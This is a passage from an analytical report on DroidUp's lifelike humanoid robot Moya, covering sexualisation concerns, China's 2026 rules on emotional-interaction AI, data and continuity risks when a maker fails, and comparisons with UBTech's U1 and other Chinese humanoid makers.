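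Finally, a robot may give other people an excuse to stay away. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argued in *Alone Together* (2011) that machines offer the feeling of companionship without the demands of friendship, and that people may come to prefer this. The trials so far do not show that this happens to most users, and some Eilik owners had the opposite experience. In a care home, however, other people may decide how much human company a resident gets. A son might visit less often because his mother "has Moya now", or a manager might cut the hours of the person who runs the afternoon tea. Staff could check for this by counting visits and conversations for a month before the robot arrives and again six months later.

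### Will people sexualise it?

Some outlets have already described Moya as a "robot girlfriend". *Robot girlfriends are a reality as Chinese company creates $173,000 AI companion* (Fan, 2026) used the phrase less than two weeks after the launch, two months before eWeek attributed a "robot girlfriend" pitch to DroidUp. eWeek may therefore have been repeating other outlets' language. New Atlas also wrote that it was easy to imagine people sexualising an attractive, customisable robot.

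DroidUp has not been quoted offering Moya for sex, and Li is wary even of emotional companionship for adults. The company's choices still raise the question of sex, since its launch images showed a woman and it promises to customise Moya's looks. BGR reports that visitors to the launch saw several Moyas with slightly different faces, and that DroidUp plans a male version.

Research supports the critics on how the public will respond. In *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots* (2017), Megan Strait and colleagues analysed comments on online videos of robots and found that commenters often sexualised robots that looked like women. A business that puts Moya in its lobby should expect some visitors to grope it or make crude remarks, possibly in front of children or a receptionist who has to work beside it. Staff would need permission to stop them, as they would stop a visitor from damaging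 a display.

Others object to the ideal behind the design. *A New Breed of Sex Robots and Sex Dolls*, a chapter in Julie Wosk's book on artificial women, describes the perfect woman of films and television as always caring and in a good mood, and notes that roboticists want the same empathy in companions and caregivers. A female Moya that never gets tired or annoyed fits this pattern even if nobody touches it. A male version would address this objection only if DroidUp also gave it the caring jobs.

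There is much less evidence about whether sexual use of robots harms people. *I, Sex Robot* (2018), by Chantal Cox-George and Susan Bewley, looked for studies of the health effects of sex robots and found no empirical research on the promised benefits or the feared harms. Craig Harper and colleagues compared 158 sex doll owners with 135 non-owners in *Exploring the Psychological Characteristics and Risk-Related Cognitions of Individuals Who Own Sex Dolls* (2023). The owners were more likely to regard women as impossible to understand, but reported less inclination towards sexual aggression. The study relied on volunteers' answers at one point in time, so it can't show how owning a doll affects people.

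Ciriello (2024), in *The AI sexbot industry is just getting started*, suggests treating sexbot use like gambling and other behaviour that can become a problem. Chinese law leaves less room for that approach because new rules on human-like AI forbid providers to spread obscene or pornographic content. A companion that talked about sex would therefore be risky even if its body were legal. OECD's *China's Sex Toy Industry Integrates AI Amid Legal and Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that Chinese sex-toy makers showing erotic chatbots at a Shanghai expo were worried about legal and privacy risks. DroidUp could settle much of the speculation by publishing a list of changes to Moya's body and conversation that it will refuse to make.

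### Do China's rules on emotional AI cover a robot?

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The rules followed several cases of harm. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) cites a 14-year-old American boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI character, and a Chinese chat app that encouraged a 10-year-old girl to harm herself.

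When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought much would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version is fairly narrow. It applies to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction while imitating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, factual question answering and education are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The exemption should cover Moya at an information desk, but not if it gives a lonely teenager emotional support every week, even if DroidUp calls this education.

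Neither the definition nor any other article mentions robots. The draft covered "products or services" (Jia and Long, 2026, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*), while the final text refers only to services. Moya's conversation is a service whether it comes from a phone or a robot, and the rules contain no exemption for machines with bodies, so a manufacturer could make only a weak argument that a robot is a product and therefore exempt. 段 and colleagues expect a lifelike companion robot for older people to fall under several sets of rules at once, and Zhu Junchao, the lawyer consulted by Yicai, also thought the new rules would cover robots. In *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025), CCID, a Chinese research institute, had already counted humanoids among the devices that could provide emotional companionship.

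It is harder to know who would be responsible. Dong and Wang note that the draft defined a "provider" but the final text does not. If DroidUp built Moya, another company supplied its language model and a care home ran it, each could claim the duties belonged to somebody else. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that services for internal use are probably exempt because they are not offered to the public. A care home might claim this exemption, although its residents are paying customers rather than staff.

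If the rules do apply, these are the duties that would affect Moya most, based on City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text (2026):

| Article | What the provider must do | What it could mean for Moya |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | Avoid encouraging emotional dependence or aiming to replace social contact | No guilt-tripping when a resident wants to leave |
| 12 | Register users and collect their age and a guardian or emergency contact | A separate account for each resident |
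| 13 | Respond to severe distress, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is at risk | Software that recognises a crisis, and staff who can act on it |
| 14 | Offer minors no virtual partners or relatives, and get a guardian's consent for other services to under-14s | Age checks and a restricted mode for young users |
| 15 | Guide older users, warn them of risks and answer their requests for help | Training and a contact person for residents |
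| 16 | Protect conversations and let users copy and delete them | A way to separate one resident's data from another's |
| 18 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them after every two hours of continuous use | A spoken notice, since Moya has no screen |
| 19 | Stop promptly when the user asks | A voice command that always works |
| 22 | Assess safety before launching the service and report to the provincial regulator | Paperwork before the first resident uses it |

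In the translated text, the two-hour reminder applies to every user, and people who seem dependent must also get a prominent reminder that the AI generates the conversation. Latham & Watkins' summary gives the impression that the two-hour reminder is only for users who show signs of dependence. A shared Moya would rarely talk to one person for two hours, so the ban on fostering dependence would matter more. Article 10 is especially relevant to DroidUp because it covers what a service is designed to achieve as well as what it says. If DroidUp promised in a sales document that residents would no longer need visitors, the document could be evidence against the company.

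Sensitive data will also be difficult to handle. Moya might hear about an illness, a family quarrel or a bank account. The provider can't share such conversations with outsiders without clear consent or another legal basis, and it needs separate consent to train AI models on the sensitive parts. 段 and colleagues also warn that a robot in a home or hospital constantly collects information and people may not notice. If two residents talk to Moya together and only one asks to delete the conversation, DroidUp would need a way to delete that person's half without erasing the other's.

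The final rules encourage companionship services for the elderly and drop the draft's proposed ban on imitating an older user's relatives. DroidUp could therefore be freer to give Moya the face of a user's dead husband, though the rules on dependence and manipulation would still apply. A separate draft on digital humans would require a person's consent to use their sensitive data for a likeness and would restrict the use of dead people's images. It is unclear whether regulators would apply this draft to a physical robot.

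The authorities can fine a provider that refuses to correct a violation up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if it has damaged someone's life or health. The higher amount is only a sixth of the price of one Moya. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would hurt DroidUp much more. 段 and colleagues think companion robots could fall into a category of AI that strongly affects people's emotions, so DroidUp may need an expert ethics review before any penalty arises.

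### What happens if the maker fails?

The popular companion service Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). A buyer might then acquire its users' conversations, and 42 state attorneys general objected to such a sale (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

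In early December a buyer won Character.ai at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and users' data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If the court approves the sale, a different company could take control of secrets that adults have told a character.

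China's Personal Information Protection Law gives users some protection. A bankrupt company that transfers personal data must tell users who the recipient is. The recipient takes on the same duties and needs new consent to use the data for a new purpose. If the service closes, the company must delete the data. But a bankrupt start-up may have few employees left to do this, and a care home can't easily check whether data has been deleted from a server it doesn't control.

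Owners can also lose a companion robot when its maker closes. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of the robot as a friend. Embodied had not promised customers a way to keep Moxie running, but it later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers.

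Moya could fail in the same way if its conversation depends on remote computers. The new Chinese rules require a provider to warn users before it ends a service or, if it can't, to announce the closure promptly. They don't require the provider to keep the robot talking, give refunds or supply spare parts. A care home should therefore ask DroidUp for a version of the software that can run locally, and for an independent party to hold a copy that the home can use if the company closes. The contract should also let the home wipe Moya's memory itself before selling or returning the robot.

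## How does the plan differ from those of other Chinese humanoid makers?

DroidUp plans to sell businesses one expensive, lifelike model, Moya. The largest Chinese makers sell thousands of plainer, cheaper humanoids for performances, research and teaching, and they are now moving into the public-facing work DroidUp wants Moya to do. Moya's closest rival is UBTech's U1 series. The full-body U1 Pro costs a seventh as much as Moya but reportedly can't walk, and the more mobile U1 Ultra also costs less than Moya. UBTech counted more than 13,000 orders by the end of June 2026 but has had trouble filling them.

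### The market Moya is entering

Makers shipped more than 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in Chan's article. AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while American rivals such as Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most. The bank Barclays put the Chinese share at about 85 per cent.

Other estimates for the same year are higher. Counterpoint Research reported 16,000 installations worldwide in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and a Chinese industry alliance cited by CNMRA counted about 20,000 robots from Chinese companies alone. The gap between estimates widened in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 robots from one research firm, 22,000 from Counterpoint and over 30,000 from the Chinese alliance. IDC counted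 more than 19,000 for China, or 77.9 per cent of the world total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). That implies about 24,400 worldwide.

Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. Some firms may exclude wheeled robots with arms, and others may include robots that makers build for their own use. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China covers only sales to outside customers, according to a Shanghai Stock Exchange article (2026). The bank expects those sales to reach $2 billion in 2026 and $15 billion in 2030.

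Shipments are growing whichever count is right. The first-half total was almost four times that of a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000. AGIBOT had 28.8 per cent of the quarter's shipments, Unitree 26.1 and UBTech 19.8, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). DroidUp does not appear among the top five.

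Most of these robots are far cheaper than Moya. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a forecast of nearly 60,000 shipments and $1.6 billion in revenue for 2026. That is about $27,000 per robot, less than a sixth of Moya's price.

The leaders also have much more money than DroidUp. AGIBOT took in nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and Unitree made a net profit of 387 million in the first nine months, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree's profit is nearly twice the total DroidUp is known to have raised. Investors put about 93.5 billion yuan into embodied AI in the first half of 2026, more than 900 times the size of DroidUp's February funding round. AGIBOT shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months, almost double the upper end of DroidUp's production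 target for the whole year.

### What customers buy humanoids for

Entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for over 60 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Service and guidance, the category closest to Moya's proposed work, came third with about 19 per cent, or roughly 4,200 robots. Manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and logistics for 5 per cent. An earlier Counterpoint analysis, *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, put services and guidance at 15 per cent of humanoid revenue in 2025.

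DroidUp is right that customers will pay for robots that deal with the public, but it is joining a market where others already ship thousands. AGIBOT could have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026, according to INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which summarises Counterpoint's third-quarter research. One AGIBOT robot has demonstrated a tea ceremony at a Chimelong park in Zhuhai. A park operator that already has hundreds of AGIBOT robots and staff who can repair them would need a special reason to add a Moya.

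Some doubt that this demand will last. Chibo Tang, whose firm Gobi Partners invests in robotics companies, told Chan that the uses of humanoids "are still so limited" that makers struggle to reach mass production. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, considers even Chinese humanoids far too expensive for widespread use. Both criticisms apply more to Moya than to most of its rivals because it costs more and has fewer proven functions.

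### Different routes from the same race

Two teams beat DroidUp's Walker 2 in the Beijing half-marathon of April 2025, and they have since launched different kinds of robots. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics won with Tien Kung Ultra. In February 2026 it introduced Tien Kung 3.0, a general-purpose robot for which laboratories and companies can develop their own software. Noetix, a Beijing start-up, came second. Later in 2025 it launched Bumi, a child-sized robot for schools and families, at 9,998 yuan, about 1/120 of Moya's price.

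DroidUp chose to give its running robot a humanlike face. The robot half-marathon soon became a poor advertisement for specialist robot makers. Honor, a phone maker that had shown its first humanoid only in March 2026, won the next race that April in just over 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance.

The table compares Moya with some of the main Chinese alternatives. A dash means that no well-documented list price is available.

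| Maker and robot | Main customers | Intended work | Price in yuan | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidUp Moya | Businesses and institutions | Reception, care, companionship | 1.2 million (reported) | Exhibitions; no named customer |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Carmakers and electronics factories | Moving boxes, checking quality | — | Factory use, at half a worker's efficiency or less |
| Robotera L7 | Logistics firms, factories, laboratories | Sorting and handling goods | — | Company shipped over 500 humanoids in 2025 |
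| Tien Kung 3.0 | Researchers and developers | Running other people's software | — | Earlier model won the 2025 half-marathon |
| AGIBOT X2 | Rental firms, schools, venues | Performing, guiding, teaching | — | Company shipped 9,700 humanoids in six months |
| Unitree G1 | Universities, rental firms | Research, teaching, dancing | 99,000 at launch in 2024 | Company shipped over 7,000 humanoids in six months |
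| Noetix Bumi | Schools and families | Programming and play | 9,998 | Company shipped over 1,000 humanoids in 2025 |
| Galbot G1 | Shops and pharmacies | Fetching goods | — | Pharmacy project in regular operation |
| XPeng IRON | XPeng showrooms, other businesses | Guiding visitors, selling | — | Public demonstrations |
| AiMOGA Mornine | Car dealers | Greeting customers, explaining cars | 285,800 (reported) | Work in Chery showrooms |
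| Honor's humanoid | Consumers and businesses | Shopping help, inspections, companionship | — | Demonstrations and the 2026 half-marathon |
| UBTech U1 Pro | Private buyers and businesses | Companionship, reception | 169,800 | 400 ordered by one car dealer |
| UBTech U1 Ultra | Private buyers and businesses | As above, with more movement | 880,000–990,000 | No separate figures |

### Factories and shops

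UBTech, by comparison, sells humanoids for industrial work. Michael Tam, its chief brand officer, acknowledged to the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that Walker S2 was only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Customers are still buying, and Counterpoint Research reports that UBTech has since raised its forecast for Walker S shipments in 2026 to 5,000, from between 2,000 and 3,000.

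A slow robot can cover its cost in a factory because it can work through the night. Walker S2 changes its own battery, so it might work 20 hours a day. At half a person's speed, it would do 10 hours' worth of human work, more than an ordinary shift, but at 30 per cent it would do only six. Moya can't make up for poor performance with longer hours, because museum visitors come when the museum is open, and extra hours don't help someone who gets a wrong answer.

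Factory buyers can also measure what a robot is worth to them by counting the boxes it moves per hour and multiplying by the value of each. Robotera, which grew out of Tsinghua University, sells to logistics firms that can make a similar calculation with parcels. Li Qingdu regards this strict test as a reason to avoid industry and start with companionship. But the test also helps makers show that a good product works, and DroidUp has not yet offered its customers a comparable measure.

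Galbot's robots work in shops, but they mainly fetch items, which a pharmacist can easily check. Its joint pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from a pilot to regular operation, according to INFOX.ru. Galbot shipped more than 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research adds that unstaffed pharmacies have become an important source of training data. The robots' work there can therefore help improve the next version, an advantage DroidUp won't have until Moya is in regular use.

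### Carmakers and phone makers

Established consumer companies are entering the field with factories, shops and service centres that a start-up would have to build or rent. The carmaker Chery has a robotics company, AiMOGA, whose humanoid Mornine greets showroom customers and explains the cars to them. Chery can test the robot in its own business before selling it to others. DroidUp has a showroom too, but the robots are the only product there, so a successful conversation with a visitor is little evidence of how well Moya would sell cars or insurance.

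Honor, a phone company, presented its humanoid at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona and named shopping help, workplace inspections and companionship as future uses. These overlap considerably with the uses DroidUp plans for Moya. Honor already knows how to make batteries, cameras and microphones cheaply, and it can link a robot to the phones where people keep their calendars and photographs. It has much less experience with machines that can injure people by falling on them.

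XPeng, which makes electric cars, is the most direct threat in this group. When its humanoid IRON walked on stage in November 2025, it moved so naturally that some viewers accused the company of hiding a person inside. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, responded by having the covering on its leg cut open to show the machinery. This demonstration advertised a humanlike gait more convincingly than DroidUp's unexplained figure of 92 per cent.

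IRON has a human outline and soft artificial skin on its body, but a curved screen where Moya has a face. XPeng can therefore offer humanlike movement without the risk that the robot's smile will unsettle people. The company wants IRON to start as a guide, receptionist and sales assistant, and planned to begin mass production by the end of 2026. XPeng's head explained that turning screws would wear out a robot's hand in about a month, which made little economic sense in a country with affordable factory workers. Although his company owns car factories, he concluded, much as Li did, that humanoids will find work among the public sooner than on a production line.

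IRON also illustrates the case for a light robot. On 31 January 2026, the day after Moya's unveiling, an IRON fell over in front of shoppers in Shenzhen. IRON weighs about 70 kilograms, more than twice as much as Moya.

### UBTech's U1

UBTech launched a range of lifelike robots less than six weeks after announcing a consumer brand, UWorld. Founder Zhou Jian announced the brand on 20 May 2026, and the online retailer JD.com opened advance orders on 2 June, according to 李 in *机器人女友来了！优必选重磅首发，最高售价99万元*. Customers put down more than 3,000 deposits in the first eight days, and UBTech reported 13,361 orders by the launch on 30 June. That is over 12 times the 1,079 full-size humanoids it sold in all of 2025, a figure given by 王 (2026) in *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万*.

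The 3,000-yuan deposit was only 2.5 per cent of the cheapest model's price, so many customers may have paid it to hold a place in the queue while they decided whether to buy. The orders are good evidence of interest in lifelike robots, but weaker evidence that 13,000 people will buy one.

The U1 Lite, sold at the advertised starting price of 119,800 yuan, is only a half-torso, so Moya's fair competitors are the two full-body models. According to Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026), the Pro costs 169,800 yuan, and the Ultra costs 880,000 yuan in its female version and 990,000 yuan in its male one. The full-size female U1 is 1.68 metres tall and weighs 35.2 kilograms, which is close to Moya's size. The male is 1.83 metres tall and weighs 42 kilograms.

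#### Moya against the Pro

The Pro stands in a fixed spot and can't walk on its own or do housework, according to CFi's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal that summarises brokers' research. If that is right, the Pro lacks the ability to walk that distinguishes Moya from older lifelike robots such as Nadine.

The Pro's inability to walk hardly matters for desk work and conversation, and it makes the robot less likely to fall. Under the same assumptions, the Pro would cost about 25 yuan an hour, compared with 180 for Moya. Even a museum that preferred Moya would have to decide whether its ability to walk was worth an extra million yuan.

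Private buyers might be more disappointed. At the launch, Zhou defended the U1's pricing by arguing that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan was not expensive for a robot that could do housework and provide emotional company. The Pro is in that price range but, by CFi's account, provides only emotional company.

#### Moya against the Ultra

UBTECH describes the Ultra as "high-dynamic", which suggests it can move around, although the launch release gives no walking speed or range. Judging by the published details, the Ultra is the better match for Moya. Moya costs about 36 per cent more than the female Ultra and 21 per cent more than the male.

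UBTech has far more money, experience and buying power than DroidUp, yet it charges five times as much for a female Ultra as for a Pro. If greater mobility accounts for most of the difference, Moya's price may reflect an engineering cost that DroidUp can't easily avoid. Zhou has acknowledged that the range has some room for profit, so UBTech may also be charging wealthy customers what they will pay.

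#### What UBTech has published

UBTech has given customers more technical detail than DroidUp has. It says its U1 has 88 degrees of freedom, produces an intuitive response within 500 milliseconds and keeps its lip movements within 20 milliseconds of its voice. People generally don't notice a lip-sync error that small, but half a second is a slow reply by human standards.

The company also claims that its software recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90 per cent accuracy. As with Moya's 92 per cent, the release doesn't describe the test. The test matters because recognising an actor's angry face in good light is much easier than noticing that an 80-year-old is upset but hiding it.

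Moya's battery life is a limitation. 李 puts it at two to four hours, while DroidUp claims six for Walker 3, which doesn't have Moya's heated skin.

Privacy is better documented for the U1 than for Moya. UBTech encrypts users' conversations and stores them on the robot by default, and does not require users to upload them, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1, says orders secure 11,000* (2026). A hospital or bank would have to ask DroidUp for the same information about Moya.

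UBTech allows only adults to buy or use its U1, and owners can't develop their own software for it. Moya could therefore appeal to schools and research laboratories if DroidUp gave them a way to program it. Both of UBTech's rules conflict with its other plans for the robot. Its release lists research and education among the U1's uses, and the company intends to donate customised robots to recipients including children growing up apart from their parents.

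UBTech plans to give away 100 robots in 2026 that reproduce the faces and voices of designated people. Those donations will also test how far a lifelike robot should imitate a real person. The results would be useful to DroidUp, whose interchangeable faces allow the same kind of imitation.

### Has UBTech delivered?

UBTech says it has started deliveries, but most customers will probably have to wait until 2027. The company had promised to ship the first batch in mid-September 2026. On 28 September, after reports that the Pro would be delayed until 30 November, a customer service agent at UBTech's shop on JD.com told *National Business Daily* that the robot was still on advance sale and had not been delivered. UBTech replied the same day that the reports were wrong and that it was shipping robots in the order customers had reserved them, according to the newspaper's *仿生机器人交付延期？优必选回应：已经开始交付*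 (2026). Both the agent and the company could be right if the first robots went to customers who ordered elsewhere.

UBTech announced its first large order for the U1 on 11 November. Yongda, a Shanghai car dealer, agreed to buy 400 U1 Pros for product demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, with delivery due by the end of the year, according to 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026). At the list price the order is worth 67.9 million yuan, enough to buy 56 Moyas.

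According to CFi, those 400 robots would take up 20 to 27 per cent of the most UBTech can deliver in 2026, so that maximum must be about 1,500 to 2,000. It presumably covers only the U1, since the company expects to ship 5,000 Walker S robots. If so, UBTech could fill at most 15 per cent of the orders it had at the launch, although Zhou had said he would try to deliver them all within the year.

Too much of the artificial skin fails inspection, the supply of specially made motors is unreliable, and a new factory in Guangxi is late, according to the same article. Other makers have taken orders faster than they could fill them. Matrix Robotics had about 1,000 orders in June but had made only a few hundred robots, Chan reports.

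Counterpoint's third-quarter figures are hard to reconcile with this account. UBTech's 19.8 per cent share would be about 3,200 robots in three months, compared with roughly 1,000 in the previous six. INFOX.ru attributes the company's growth to its new lifelike series, but two days before the quarter ended, the agent at UBTech's shop said customers were still waiting. Most of the 3,200 may have been Walker S robots, or Counterpoint may have counted U1s that had left the factory but not reached their buyers. UBTech could settle this by publishing deliveries for each model.

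### Smaller lifelike makers and smaller companions

DroidUp also has rivals that specialise in faces. AheadForm, another Shanghai start-up, makes expressive robot heads with silicone skin. Its founder, Hu Yuhang, worked on facial robotics at Columbia University. In a 2024 paper in *Science Robotics*, he and his colleagues described Emo, a head that learned to predict a person's smile about 0.8 seconds before it appeared, so that it could smile at the same moment. DroidUp has published nothing comparable about Moya's face. If AheadForm put its heads on another company's walking robot, the two companies could compete with Moya without either having to develop both an expressive face and a walking body.

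EX-Robots, in the north-eastern city of Dalian, has made lifelike figures for museums and exhibitions for years. It told Reuters in 2024 that each took two weeks to a month to build and cost 1.5 to 2 million yuan. When DroidUp unveiled Moya, 1.2 million yuan therefore looked like a fair price for a lifelike robot that also walks, but it now looks high compared with the later Pro.

Noetix has experience with lifelike robots as well as cheap educational ones. It built a lifelike double of the comedian Cai Ming, which appeared with her in state television's Lunar New Year gala in February 2026. The performance reached a far larger audience than Moya's launch two weeks earlier, and it was in the cultural market, where DroidUp has found some of its first work.

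A companion robot doesn't need to be the size of a person. For customers who want company, Moya competes with small robots such as AiMOGA's MOBO and Amoo, and with Fourier's GR-3, which is larger but has no human face. The small robots can't guide a visitor through a museum, but they need less space and would do less harm if they fell. Toy-like robot animals have also had the best results in care-home trials.

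### Do the rivals help DroidUp or take its market?

UBTech's launch supports DroidUp's basic idea. By November, a large dealer was spending tens of millions of yuan to put lifelike robots in front of its customers, whereas in January Moya could have passed for a small company's eccentric project. People who have met a U1 at a showroom may be less startled by Moya, since lifelike robots seemed less eerie after repeated contact in experiments. Making more of these robots could also make silicone skin and small facial motors cheaper for all manufacturers.

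Yongda's order is not fully independent evidence of demand, because the dealer is partly a sales partner. Yongda and UBTech plan to open a centre in Shanghai that displays UBTech's full range of robots. The brokers cited by CFi expect Yongda's showrooms to be useful for trials, rentals, local repairs and collecting training data. Some of the 400 robots will therefore help sell more. A hotel that bought ten Pros just to greet its guests would be better evidence that the robots are useful.

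The 13,361 orders also don't show how many people want a robot like Moya, because UBTech published one total for all three models. If most of the deposits were for the Lite and the Pro, they indicate demand for a lifelike figure that stays in one place and costs less than 170,000 yuan. DroidUp would learn much more from the number of customers willing to pay 880,000 yuan for an Ultra.

The makers' forecasts are no more reliable. Tam cited projections that China's market for lifelike humanoids would grow from tens of billions of yuan in 2026 to a trillion in 2036. Morgan Stanley estimates that the entire Chinese humanoid market will be worth only $2 billion in 2026, or about 13.5 billion yuan. Lifelike robots are part of that market, so the figures conflict unless the projections Tam cited also count something other than robot sales.

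UBTech appears more likely to take customers from DroidUp than to create new ones for it. A business that wants a lifelike receptionist can order a Pro for a seventh of Moya's price, and one that wants more movement can order an Ultra for less than a Moya. Cautious buyers will also expect UBTech to supply parts for longer, because it is a listed company with other products to support it. DroidUp's best remaining customers are those who need a robot to walk, want one they can program, or would pay for an appearance that UBTech doesn't offer. There may be enough of them to buy a batch of 50 robots, but probably not thousands.

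UBTech's production problems have given DroidUp some time, because a customer told to wait until mid-2027 for a U1 might consider a Moya available now. But DroidUp needs the same kind of skin and small motors, buys them in much smaller quantities, and hasn't disclosed how many of its own silicone faces fail inspection.
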